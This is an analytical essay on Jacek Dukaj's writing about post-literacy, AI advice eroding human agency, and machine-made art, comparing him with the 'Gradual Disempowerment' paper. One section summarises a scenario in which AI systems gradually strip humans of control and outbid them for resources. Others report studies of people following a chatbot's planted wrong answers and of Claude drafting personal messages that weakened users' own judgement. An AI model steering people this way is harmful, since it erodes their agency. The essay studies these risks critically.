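# Jacek Dukaj on ChatGPT, artificial intelligence and AI risk

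## Who Jacek Dukaj is and what he argued in "Po piśmie"

Jacek Dukaj (born 1974) is a Polish science-fiction novelist and essayist who studied philosophy at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. His official site, dukaj.pl, lists translations into 20 languages and several prizes, including the European Union Prize for Literature. He reached a wider audience through film and television. Tomasz Bagiński's short film *The Cathedral* (2002), based on a Dukaj story, was nominated for an Academy Award, and Dukaj's novel *The Old Axolotl* inspired the Netflix series *Into the Night* (2020). *Ice*, his longest novel, appeared in Polish in 2007 and in English in November 2025. He also runs a video game studio, Dukaj Games, which plans to release its first game, an adaptation of *The Cathedral*, in 2028. By late 2023 he sat on the programme council of the Civic Congress (Kongres Obywatelski), a Polish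 forum for public debate that published his essays on AI.

Those essays treat AI as something very old. In *Sztuczna inteligencja* (Artificial Intelligence), Dukaj (2021) wrote that today's computers represent only the latest stage of a process that has been moving reason out of the human being for centuries. He calls this outside reason Logos. He expects it to take over more and more of the decisions that people used to make about their own lives, a loss of agency he calls *odpodmiotowienie*. Much of the groundwork is already in *Po piśmie* (After Writing), his 2019 book of essays about writing, what will replace it, and what sort of people will live afterwards.

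### The thesis of the book

*Po piśmie* consists of five shorter essays, most of them from 2013 to 2017, and a long title essay that draws on all of them. The literary scholar Piotr Gorliński-Kucik (2019) reconstructs the argument, with page references, in *Post-literate Poetics*. It starts from people's instinct to let others know what they have lived through, and Dukaj reads human history as the history of the means they found for this. They want to transfer experience, which means passing on what something is like from the inside. Speech and writing both do this clumsily. A sailor who has survived a shipwreck must turn it into words, and the listener must then use their own imagination to reconstruct a shipwreck from those words. Dukaj expects technology to eliminate both conversions.

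It does so in steps. *Wojna ciała z technologią* (The War of the Body with Technology; Kucharczyk, 2025) sets them out from Dukaj's book. Words come first. Figurative art, which for Dukaj includes photographs and recordings, comes next; its impressions are flat and incomplete, but nobody has to decode them. Augmented reality then lays artificial objects over what the senses perceive, and virtual reality replaces the whole scene, though both still go through the eyes, ears and skin. The last step is a mind-machine interface that would bypass the senses and stimulate the cortex directly. Kucharczyk considers this step futurology, but Dukaj needs it because it is the only one at which the coding and decoding stop.

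Dukaj divides this sequence of techniques into three epochs: oral, literate and post-literate. Each epoch has its own *myślunek*, which Gorliński-Kucik's translator renders as "mindstyle", meaning the way of reasoning, feeling and behaving that the main means of transfer trains into people. Dukaj suggests that pre-literate people thought in verbs, that literate people think in nouns, and that post-literate people will think in adjectives, because the quality of an experience will matter more to them than who did what. By post-literacy he means the condition in which writing is no longer the main way to think or to pass on experience. He places the present somewhere in the transition to it. A Netflix series, for instance, still belongs to writing because it has a script and a plot, but it already leads towards packaged experience.

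Dukaj argues that writing took over when farming and towns produced a surplus that somebody had to record. People then learned through writing to reason logically, to work with symbols and abstractions, and to concentrate on one thing for a long time. He regards this as an unnatural achievement. In "Too long, didn't read...", a 2010 article for the weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny*, he argued that music, pictures and theatre rely on senses that evolution spent millions of years refining, while reading has to reformat the brain of each new reader. According to Kucharczyk, Dukaj cited experiments in which imagining a small letter activated different neurons from imagining a capital one. In a 2019 interview with the portal Onet he went further, describing writing as something forced into every individual by violence.

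Dukaj (2023) later called this habit "thinking through writing" in *Uratować ludzkość czy zachować wartości?* (Save Humanity or Keep Our Values?), an essay on democracy and global threats. He defines it as thinking in long chains of cause and effect that rest on abstractions, symbols and numbers. In his example, a shopper who sees a higher price and counts the money in a wallet understands inflation at once, but nobody can see in the same way that human activity has raised average temperatures. To understand that, one has to read charts and tables, grasp some statistics, and know something about nonlinear processes and how scientists model complex systems.

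Dukaj gives several reasons why writing should lose its place. Reading takes too long, and people can now succeed at work and belong to a community without much of it. The only advantage he still grants writing is that it trains long attention. He also mentions that IQ scores have been falling for decades in the countries where the new media are most developed. He does not treat this as bad news, because the IQ test is itself a product of literate culture and somebody will soon devise another measure. His objection to the test is fair up to a point, but it also means that no measured decline could ever count against post-literacy, since every test that might detect one comes from literate culture.

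Dukaj's own history of writing exposes a bigger gap in the argument. If writing began with the recording of surplus, it began as bookkeeping, and grain ledgers, like statutes and proofs, don't transfer experience. A perfect machine for sharing experience might therefore make the novel obsolete without replacing any of these. The AI essays can be read as filling this gap with an account in which the symbols remain but machines take over the work of operating on them.

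### Experiencers, and tools that become subjects

Dukaj calls the people at the end of this process *przeżywacze*, from the verb *przeżywać*, to live through or experience. He means people through whom experiences flow, and the natural English word is "experiencers". The English abstract of Kucharczyk's article has "survivors", presumably because the closely related verb *przeżyć* can also mean to survive, but Dukaj's term has nothing to do with survival.

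Dukaj's argument that better media lead to a different kind of person depends on identity. If people are what they have experienced, then moving experiences from one head to another also moves what those people are made of. Dukaj describes a circle of Facebook users in which "John lives Frank who lives Pierre", and so on through Svetlana, Mariko and Li until somebody lives John. None of them can check where an experience came from, and Dukaj thinks they will have no reason to, because the experience is authentic for whoever has it. Fiction and fact then stop being opposites. He compares this state to what psychologists call flow, in which someone absorbed in an activity loses track of time and self. Kucharczyk stresses that these people are passive, acting only on impulses from the stream and no longer doing the things that used to give life meaning.

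Much of the argument depends on that first supposition. Many people would say that they are also what they have decided, promised or refused, and none of this passes to someone who only receives the feeling of it. Flow is also an awkward comparison, because a climber or pianist in flow is doing something difficult and doing it well, not passively receiving other people's sensations.

In the other half of his thesis, Dukaj describes the history of technology as the emancipation of tools, the things that mediate between a subject, who acts, and an object, which is acted upon. His formula is that playing a game turns its rules into a subject. Gorliński-Kucik illustrates this with literature. Writers, critics and scholars refer to one another's texts and conventions and believe they are playing a game called literature, but in Dukaj's view the game is playing them. Dukaj similarly says of language,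 "What uses us here has no intellect, no intention, no will."

His story "Imperium chmur" (The Empire of Clouds, 2018) shows the mechanism more clearly than the essay does. Kiyoko, a Japanese secretary, takes down the speech of the inventor Ochocki. Kanji is too slow to write, so she uses a quicker script that resembles painting and later converts her notes into kanji. The two versions sound alike but differ in meaning, and the difference contains usable knowledge about a metal lighter than air. Neither of them put that knowledge there or can explain it, but Japan builds an empire on it. In the story's words, "Thought does not need the thinker"; a hand and a pen are enough. Two years after *Po piśmie*, Dukaj made this idea central to his definition of AI as operations on symbols that produce new meanings although nobody performing them understands what the symbols mean.

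Something with no intellect, intention or will is a "subject" in roughly the sense that genes are selfish in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, one of the books Dukaj refers to. The word describes which side adapts to the other. Read this way, the claim is quite plausible, since people do reshape their habits around scripts, forms and timetables. It doesn't support the idea that the tools want anything, and Dukaj does not say they do.

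### Tabaczyński's objections and the partial defence

The critic Michał Tabaczyński reviewed the book in the online magazine *Dwutygodnik* and complained that Dukaj flattens both narrative and society. Gorliński-Kucik reports this criticism in some detail before answering it.

Tabaczyński says Dukaj reduces the literature of the age of writing to plot. He draws on Roland Barthes, the media theorist Jay David Bolter and literary history to show that people wrote and thought in non-linear ways when writing was at its height. If so, fragmented and associative thinking cannot be the mark of a new epoch. He also accuses Dukaj of repeating a "Gutenbergian myth" that print was a revolution, when it was a slow change, and of ignoring remediation, the way old and new media keep reshaping one another. Television influenced the internet, for example, and is now becoming more like it under the internet's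 influence. To explain how society forms people, Tabaczyński prefers Pierre Bourdieu's theory of habitus, the set of dispositions that people absorb from their surroundings. On this view, writing is only one influence, alongside bodily movement, the symbolism of space, gender and class.

Gorliński-Kucik agrees with some of this and disputes the rest. He replies that Dukaj knows not all literature tells a story, and claims only that the linear novel had the strongest and furthest-reaching effect. On revolution, he answers that Dukaj insists the present is transitional, and that *Old Axolotl*, Dukaj's own digital novel with hyperlinks and graphics, suggests he has not overlooked remediation. These answers are reasonable, but the first makes the boundary between the epochs less clear. If the literate age contains a large non-linear minority, the boundary is a matter of proportion, which somebody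 would have to measure.

His reply on society is weaker. He argues that writing itself has shaped the conditions that produce a habitus. That may be true of school and law, but it is hard to see how it applies to posture, or to the division between men and women, which people without writing also had.

The main defence of *Po piśmie* is about genre. Gorliński-Kucik proposes reading it as a literary essay by a futurist, like the essays of Stanisław Lem, who got many intermediate stages wrong and still predicted a fair amount. Dukaj invites this reading by calling the book "a jam session of associations and hypotheses" and saying that he took every brick of his theory from other people. For Gorliński-Kucik, if Dukaj is wrong, the reader has still had a good time, and if he is right, it is a great book. Gorliński-Kucik concedes, however, that Dukaj's vision is too total.

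That defence works for the book but not for the essays that followed. In a 2023 argument about whether democracies can cope with climate change and AI, Dukaj takes as a premise that people now do less of their thinking through writing. That is a claim about real voters, so it needs evidence about them, which a jam session does not provide.

Kucharczyk's article is the most recent of these readings and the gloomiest. Gorliński-Kucik reads *Po piśmie* as neither lament nor praise, but as an argument followed to its conclusion. Kucharczyk thinks Dukaj has correctly spotted the beginnings of a dystopia that is now growing fast. As evidence, he cites the shift in social media from Facebook's discussion threads to Instagram's photographs and then TikTok's short videos. The sequence is suggestive, but it leaves out the chatbot, which most people use by reading and writing sentences. He raises one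 objection to the 2010 article, which is that Dukaj forgets that literature is unpredictable and produces meanings that go beyond its plots.

Kucharczyk also turns to "Linia oporu" (The Line of Resistance), a short novel from 2010 set in a world that has solved its problems of money and health. Its hero, Paweł Kostrzewa, is 27 and designs meanings of life for bored users of virtual worlds, but cannot find one for himself. He remarks that an absolutely free man is indistinguishable from an empty one. The novel came out nine years before *Po piśmie* and shows the drawbacks of the coming world much more clearly than the essay does.

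### Dukaj's statements on AI, by date

Dukaj's signed essays are the most reliable record of his views on AI. The two Civic Congress essays mention OpenAI and GPT-3, a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue text). Neither names ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, between the two essays.

- 2017: the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza* printed a lecture on what art becomes under AI, Dukaj's *Sztuka w czasach sztucznej inteligencji* (Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence). It went into *Po piśmie*, and the site Teologia Polityczna reprinted it in March 2023.
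- December 2021: the essay on AI and the loss of agency came out in Pomorski Thinkletter's *Człowiek vs. algorytmy i sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), a Civic Congress issue on people and algorithms. The Congress reissued it on 10 February 2022 as Dukaj (2022), in *Sztuczna inteligencja*.
- December 2023: the Congress published Dukaj's essay on whether humanity can contain dangerous technologies and stay democratic.
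- Probably around the turn of 2024: Dukaj debated the physicist Andrzej Dragan on Maciej Kawecki's YouTube channel mk_thisisit, under the title "The End of Man". A machine-made summary on TubeGraph has the speakers discussing the recent American and British approval of a gene therapy for sickle-cell disease, which regulators granted in November and December 2023. The exact date is unconfirmed. According to TubeGraph, the two disagreed about what intelligence is: operations on symbols for Dukaj, the compression of data for Dragan.
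- Undated, after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic: an interview on the same channel covered AI, genetic engineering and privacy, again going by a machine-made summary on TubeGraph.
- May 2026: Dukaj spoke about collaborative storytelling at the Madeira Games Summit, which GamesMarket's *Madeira Games Summit 2026 reveals full speaker lineup* dates to 7 and 8 May. In a video interview there, Gamereactor's *From the book to the video game*, he said that AI would make storytelling in games cheaper and easier.

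## How good advice from AI takes away human agency

Dukaj begins his essay on AI and agency by dividing the movement of reason out of the human head into four stages, setting aside the usual worry about what a thinking machine will do to people. Before the first stage, there was a mind with its own private representations of the world. Language turned these into symbols, and people began to discuss what to do before they did it, so some of the planning took place between them instead of inside any one of them. Dukaj counts this as the birth of AI. Writing, the second stage, made the symbols independent of the people who used them. Someone could now follow instructions in another text to carry out operations on the symbols without knowing what they meant, and arrive at something nobody had thought of. A child doing long division works roughly like this. In the third stage, a machine takes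 over from the child, with an algorithm for each operation and no awareness of what the symbols mean. In the fourth, the symbols represent the human being, whom the machine now processes as a model.

The last stage doesn't quite belong in the series, because the first three differ in who or what handles the symbols, while the fourth differs in what the symbols are about. People were also modelling people long before computers. In the eighteenth century, insurers used mortality tables to price life insurance. Computers add detail, since a mortality table groups together everyone aged forty, while a recommendation system keeps a separate profile for each user.

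### The Chinese room

In the debate with Dragan, Dukaj defined all intelligence, not only the artificial kind, as operations on symbols. According to TubeGraph's summary, he offered the Chinese room as an exact illustration.

The American philosopher John Searle published this thought experiment in 1980. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since a computer does only what the man does. Dukaj doesn't dispute this. He thinks Searle has described intelligence very well, because the room gives good answers although nobody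 in it understands them.

Dragan objected that the room would then be intelligent, which he considered absurd. He himself defined intelligence as the compression of data, a more precise and measurable version of the ability to see analogies. He also held that a program can compress data without being conscious.

That last point makes his objection harder to defend. If intelligence doesn't require consciousness, the man's incomprehension isn't enough to disqualify the room. There would be a better reason to disqualify it if the rulebook were just an enormous list of questions and answers, which compresses nothing, but no such list could exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A rulebook that fits in a room has to compress, by using regularities in Chinese and in the world. A room that worked would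 therefore be intelligent by Dragan's definition, and the two men disagree about less than they seemed to.

The two definitions do differ on language models. By Dukaj's, a language model is intelligent because it operates on symbols, which makes a pocket calculator intelligent too. By Dragan's, a language model is intelligent to a degree. If a model gives probability p to the word that actually comes next, that word can be stored in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for 1 in 1,024. Models that predict better therefore compress better, and they can be ranked by how well they do it. Dukaj's definition has no such scale. This is awkward for his essay, because its argument starts from the claim that AI decides better than people do, and defining intelligence as "operations on symbols" gives no way to judge which operations are better.

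Neither definition settles whether a system that reports pain feels any. TubeGraph's summary of the undated interview with Dukaj distinguishes the signal a nerve sends from the experience of being hurt. People attribute that experience to a dog partly because it yelps and partly because its nervous system resembles theirs. A program has no nervous system, so its behaviour is the only evidence available. A language model's behaviour is poor evidence, because the model has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain. Dukaj's argument about agency doesn't depend on the answer, because an adviser can run someone's life whether or not it feels anything.

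### From good advice to lost agency

Dukaj made that argument when hardly anyone had asked a chatbot for advice about their life. He does not number the steps, but they are these:

1. A decision that AI makes for someone is objectively better than any decision that person would make alone.
2. People who follow AI live longer, healthier, happier and richer lives than people who refuse.
3. People know this, so their freedom to refuse is only the freedom to make a mistake.
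4. After two or three generations have grown up this way, everyone follows AI's advice and orders by reflex, as people already follow GPS and Google Maps.
5. People therefore lose their agency although nobody conspired against them, Big Tech wished them no harm, and they did not become stupid.

Dukaj compares anyone who holds out to little Jaś in the Polish saying, who lets his ears freeze to spite his mother.

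Dukaj describes two ways of losing agency. An individual loses it when an outside model of that person gains power over them. He thinks this can happen because people largely don't understand themselves, and the model reveals patterns in their behaviour that they cannot change even once they know about them, so whoever can predict the behaviour can also steer it. Civilisation loses agency as outside reason takes over one area of life after another. Many of his examples of this second loss have little to do with computers. He describes corporations as logical machines in which people are interchangeable parts, and he mentions handbooks on work-life balance, diets, hormones and psychotherapy alongside Tinder and Facebook.

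The numbered steps support the first loss much better than the second. They describe people who obey an adviser because its advice is good for them. An employee, however, follows a company procedure because she wants to keep her job, and the procedure may be excellent for the company and bad for her. Even without a conspiracy, the adviser may also serve its owner's interests. A dating app earns money from people who keep using it, so its owner's interests may conflict with helping them find a partner.

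Dukaj says that people dimly notice the loss and that it hurts their pride. He describes two ways they have dulled the pain since the early twentieth century. One is to put their agency into ever narrower and less important choices where they feel absolutely free, such as which football club to support, which celebrity to follow or what to wear. The other is to move it into fiction and spend the evening as a hero who changes the course of history single-handed. He expects programs like GPT-3 to take over the fiction as well. He also counts sexual freedom among the less important choices, which is a little unfair, because people have gone to prison for wanting to decide that for themselves.

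### Better by what measure?

Dukaj explains "rational" as "profitable, right, effective", as though the three always went together. They more or less do in navigation, where the driver chooses the destination, everyone agrees that less time on the road is better, and satellite data are more reliable than the driver's memory. But he also applies the claim to a person's profession and relationships, where the choice is largely about what to count as a good outcome. If a woman is deciding whether to leave a well-paid job to look after a parent, an adviser could tell her what each option would cost and how people in her position tended to feel five years later, but she would still have to decide how much any of that mattered.

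Dukaj's point that people are opaque to themselves doesn't make an accurate prediction of their choices good advice. A model might predict better than a smoker can that he will buy another packet tomorrow, but that gives him no reason to buy it. Prediction gives power over people, as Dukaj says, but it doesn't make the resulting decisions better for them.

Step 1 has some support where there is an agreed standard. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on four well-known biases, including the tendency to keep spending on something because of the money already spent on it. AI advice reduced bias, but the size of the effect depended on the bias and on how the designers presented the advice, which falls far short of showing that the advice is "better than any individual decision".

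At least one study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), has directly tested the promise of a better life in step 2. Its 2,302 participants in Britain each talked with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. The well-being of those who had discussed a problem was no better than the control group's, and it had been slightly worse right after the conversation.

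These results change Dukaj's argument but don't refute it. People followed the advice at a high rate, and more than 60% of the time even when an automated grader rated the stakes as high, without any measurable gain over small talk. So the habit of following advice can spread even if step 2 is false. However, people had only one conversation with a model from 2024, a few weeks is a short time in which to improve a life, and people may not have followed the advice they said they followed.

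### Do people follow by reflex?

No experiment can cover two or three generations, but several have tested what people do now when the advice is wrong. In the first of three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Some worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, also GPT-4o, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. When they consulted it and received a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong.

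The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answer was the one intuition suggests, and people got more than half the puzzles wrong without help, so many of them would have given the same answer anyway. The drop of about fourteen points in the overall score measures the harm better.

People are also better at rejecting wrong advice when they have a stake in the answer and quickly learn whether they were right. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, with a lottery ticket on top, and told them at once whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted right advice slightly more often. This suggests that people don't follow AI advice purely by reflex. The result is less reassuring for the decisions Dukaj has in mind, such as choosing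 a career, because nobody learns within seconds whether they chose well, and many people never find out.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, found still more resistance, with participants overriding the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice, so people were still using their freedom to make mistakes, which Dukaj might find somewhat reassuring. But they did reject wrong advice more often than correct advice. In one condition, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong recommendations and 32.2% of the correct ones. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from wrong.

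All these figures measure how often people follow advice, but Dukaj's conclusion depends on why they follow it. A patient who asks a doctor for reasons, finds them convincing and takes the pills has still made a decision about her own life. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by reasons from deferring to whoever gives them. Their participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, yet changed their moral judgements just as much after advice from either. *Tailored to you* (2026), which reviews this work, reports low rates of adoption for badly justified advice. Step 3 does not allow for people being convinced by reasons. It treats accepting good advice as surrender and rejecting it as error, so neither counts as agency.

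GPS is a poor example for the same reason. Shaw and Nave use it to illustrate "cognitive offloading", in which someone deliberately hands over a limited task. They contrast this with "cognitive surrender", in which someone stops evaluating altogether. A driver who uses GPS may forget the way to her sister's house, but she still decides for herself whether to visit.

Something closer to Dukaj's fear occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could undermine a person's own judgement. In some, Claude wrote entire personal messages on matters of value, which users then appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they increased over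 time. Users also rated conversations of this kind more highly. This is consistent with Dukaj's remark that the average person always chooses what is easier and more pleasant, but it casts some doubt on his claim that the AI is really doing people good.

So the weakest part of the argument is its requirement that the advice be good. People will hand over decisions to a fluent, convenient adviser, sometimes even when it is wrong. They can lose agency this way without step 1 or step 2, but the argument then loses what made Dukaj's version interesting, which is that people get something worth having in return.

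### Grandchildren who don't mind, and a program that votes

Dukaj himself raises two difficulties, the first being that the people who lose their agency may not mind. Technology changes values, so children and grandchildren raised on AI's decisions will judge the result by standards that AI helped to form. They may be happy and find the worry contrived. He points out that a Polish nobleman of the sixteenth or seventeenth century would already see people today as automata.

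Dukaj's picture of a steady decline in agency since the invention of language depends on comparing everyone today with a small elite of the past. The nobleman could decide so much about his own life partly because the serfs on his land could decide so little about theirs, and there were far more serfs than noblemen. A serf's descendant who can choose her job, her husband and where to live has gained agency, even if using Tinder then reduces it.

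The underlying problem is still real. A critic can't dismiss the grandchildren's contentment as worthless because a machine shaped their values, since by Dukaj's account writing and the corporation shaped the critic's values too. Dukaj never claims that his own values are exempt. At the beginning of the essay he says that whether the process is good or bad depends on the culture in which one grew up, and near the end he asks what exactly people are losing. So he predicts a change and calls it a loss by present standards, which may be the only standards available to someone writing in 2021.

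His second difficulty begins with a way AI could help voters. Memes, fake news and psychological manipulation influence how people vote, and once they have calmed down, some cannot explain their choice. Dukaj attributes to Slavoj Žižek and Yuval Harari the proposal to let an algorithm decide instead. A program that a voter has set up in advance to match her deepest convictions would not get angry or frightened on polling day, so its vote might be more truly hers than the one she would have cast. She would give up agency in the polling booth but gain more control over whether her vote reflects her convictions.

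Dukaj then asks where those deepest convictions come from if AI makes more and more of the voter's decisions for her. Parents, priests and newspapers have always shaped people's convictions, but they didn't also fill in the ballot. If the same system first shapes a person's preferences and later consults them, its measurements will reflect its own influence, and the voter will have no independent measure to compare them with. Freezing the program at some early date would break the loop, but then a woman's vote at fifty would reflect her convictions at twenty. The proposal also shifts manipulation from the voter to the program, because anyone who wants to swing the election now has a reason to tamper with it.

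### "Gradual Disempowerment"

Three years after Dukaj's essay, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also argued that humanity could lose control without any machine rebelling. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Those reasons weaken once AI does the work. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

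Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Attempts to fix one system can also make people more dependent on another. If a state taxes the profits of AI and pays everyone an income, its citizens can still buy things, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

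Dukaj would recognise much of this. Nobody has to plot anything, each step benefits somebody, and every AI system may do exactly what its user asked while people as a whole lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have made no sense to many earlier societies. They try to avoid this problem by asking how a culture affects human welfare. Dukaj can't use that approach, because welfare rises in his story.

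The mechanisms differ, however. Dukaj's person loses agency by accepting advice, so she could in principle keep it by refusing and living worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* her refusal would achieve very little, because her employer and her government have stopped needing her whether or not she takes AI's advice. The paper also argues that AI breaks with the past, because earlier technologies still needed people to take part, while Dukaj sees one process running from the first words to the latest model. They disagree almost completely about the people who work in institutions. Dukaj sees a company's staff as replaceable parts in a logical machine, while Kulveit and colleagues think the ability of officials and soldiers to refuse an order is one of the main things that keep a state tied to human interests.

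In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but no longer control anything, which is close to the comfortable future that Dukaj describes. They also allow for a much worse ending, absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some cannot afford necessities. Dukaj's comfortable ending depends on outside reason continuing to optimise for human well-being after people have stopped deciding what it should aim for. His essay doesn't explain why it would, and competition between firms and states gives us fairly good grounds to expect that it won't.

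Experiments on advice-taking are much more relevant to Dukaj's version than to this one. The relevant evidence for this one would be figures such as the share of national income that goes to workers, or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they all assume progress in AI will continue without interruption. Only part of Dukaj's case depends on this assumption. He needs it for his third generation of reflexive followers, but he thinks corporations and their procedures had taken much of people's agency before anyone built a language model.

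## Stories and art made by machines

Dukaj had already written an essay about machine-made art, *Sztuka w czasach sztucznej inteligencji*, when he predicted in 2021 that programs like GPT-3 would take over people's fiction. A footnote in *Maszynom (inteligentnym) wbrew?* (In Defiance of Intelligent Machines?), by the media scholar Piotr Zawojski (2019), dates the essay's first printing, in *Gazeta Wyborcza*, to 4–5 November 2017. That was two years before *Po piśmie* and five before ChatGPT.

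The essay fits a little awkwardly into the book. Unlike a sailor who survived a shipwreck, a program that writes about one has no experience to transfer, so what the reader lives through didn't come from anybody. Dukaj replies that readers will get used to this.

### From Benjamin's aura to the machine-written novel

Dukaj starts from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who finished the last version of his essay on art and mechanical reproduction in 1939. Benjamin wanted to know how photography, film and the gramophone were changing art. He used "aura" for what a work has when it exists only as an original, in one place and at one time. Dukaj's example is an actor playing Hamlet on a particular night.

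Dukaj thinks digital technology has made Benjamin's distinction obsolete. He argues that people reach art only through their senses and a machine can record anything the senses pick up, so a recording of *Hamlet* differs from the performance only in resolution, which engineers will keep improving. Whatever aura remains is in the audience. People book the evening, buy tickets and travel across town for sights and sounds they could have had at home, and the effort puts them in a state that Dukaj compares to a religious one. His account leaves out that an actor on stage can hear the audience laugh and slow down for it, which a recording can't do at any resolution.

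Dukaj thinks the important question now is whether a human made the work at all. For this purpose, he defines AI as knowledge about people that exists outside people and helps to produce and deliver what satisfies their needs. This includes spelling checkers and film studios' audience research. It excludes pocket calculators, which hold no knowledge about people, though his later definition includes them. He says the makers of almost every Hollywood film repeatedly adjust it to marketing data before it reaches cinemas. AI can therefore transform culture long before the technological singularity, the supposed moment when it improves itself too fast for humans to follow.

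Dukaj reports that most people in what he calls commercial cognitive science expect AI to eventually satisfy 100% of human needs. He doesn't name any of them, and the figure is hard to take literally. People need to be needed by others, and that need would be harder to satisfy if AI met everyone's needs.

Dukaj expects audiences to resist machine-made art at first. They come to distrust polished work and prize whatever looks unmistakably human, a preference he also uses to explain the success of clumsy YouTube and Instagram stars and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. But he thinks this "fetish" of authenticity will pass. In the test he proposes, someone reads a traditional novel several hundred pages long, gets drawn in and identifies with the characters, and then learns that a neural network wrote it. The reader might stop believing in the characters and disown the feelings, but Dukaj bets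 that the characters will stay as human as before and that some of their humanity will rub off on the program.

Dukaj also describes how machine-made culture becomes less dependent on people. At first, programs learn from what humans have created, and humans decide whether the result is any good. Later, programs learn more and more from other programs' work, and they check their own against internal models of an audience whose tastes earlier programs formed. Dukaj compares this to a servant who brings his master's favourite dishes before the master asks for them, until it is hard to say whose taste it is.

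The second tie looks stronger than he allows, because a studio that tested its films only on simulated viewers would find out fairly soon if real viewers stopped paying. But if those real viewers have watched machine-made films since childhood, what they pay for is only weak evidence of what they would otherwise have liked.

In his passage on GPT-3, Dukaj wrote that such programs were learning to create ever more absorbing and addictive stories, which people would live through more deeply and receive as "more and more human". He didn't say that readers would mistake the author for a person. In his test with the novel, the reader knows who wrote it and stays moved.

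### Three claims that need different evidence

Dukaj treats three claims here as one: that machines can write well, that audiences will prefer the result, and that the author will stop mattering. One can be true without the others. For example, chess fans still watch Magnus Carlsen even though they know that a program on a phone would beat him.

Dukaj answers the claim about quality by arguing that "machines cannot be creative" is either metaphysics, which nobody can check, or a statement about measurable behaviour. If it is about behaviour, he says, programs were already as creative as people in some fields by 2017. Zawojski agrees with him about creativity but is less sure that he is right to dismiss "machines have no soul" as a relic of Turing's time. Dukaj's argument is good, but the evidence he gave in 2017 was much weaker, because readers who can't distinguish a program's poem from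 a human one may have seen only the best of many attempts.

He also says two different things about poetry. Early in the essay, he says programs write poems with the same emotional and intellectual effect as human ones. Near the end, he calls poetry one of the last places free of outside reason, along with small-scale painting and non-commercial dance, because a poet doesn't have to explain a line to anybody. In a big-budget film, by contrast, the hero does something in scene 117 because of what happened to him in scene 112. If Dukaj meant this as a forecast of which arts machines would master last, he had it roughly backwards. Programs could produce passable poems and pictures well before they could produce a feature film, and a neural network can write a line of poetry without being able to give a reason for it.

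Michał Strachowski, in *Obrazy przyszłości* (Images of the Future), complains that the essay never defines art and discusses no works that combine art with AI. His counterexample is Gerhard Richter's stained-glass window for Cologne Cathedral, commissioned in 2002, for which a computer placed 11,500 squares in 72 colours at random. The complaint about the definition is fair, and it matters because Dukaj mostly judges art by its effect on an audience, but says in a postscript that modern art depends on winning influence among curators and critics, with whom a program would have trouble building personal relationships. The window is a weaker objection, because a random arrangement uses no knowledge about people and so has nothing to do with AI by Dukaj's definition.

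### Deezer: plenty of music, few listeners

Music streaming figures are a rough guide to what audiences prefer. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent rather than people listening. If that share still held, genuine plays would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

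This shows that the supply of machine-made music can grow rapidly without demand from listeners, and that some uploaders care more about earning royalties from fake plays than about being heard.

But it isn't a fair contest, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners are unlikely to come across one by accident. Also, the first percentage covers one day's uploads, while the second compares AI tracks with a catalogue that includes decades of famous songs. Most new human recordings would do badly in that comparison too. A better test would be to recommend unlabelled tracks of both kinds equally often and count how many people came back to them.

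Dukaj also predicts a program that knows one listener's tastes and composes for that listener. Deezer's figures give very little indication of whether people would want this.

### Tokarczuk and the author who still matters

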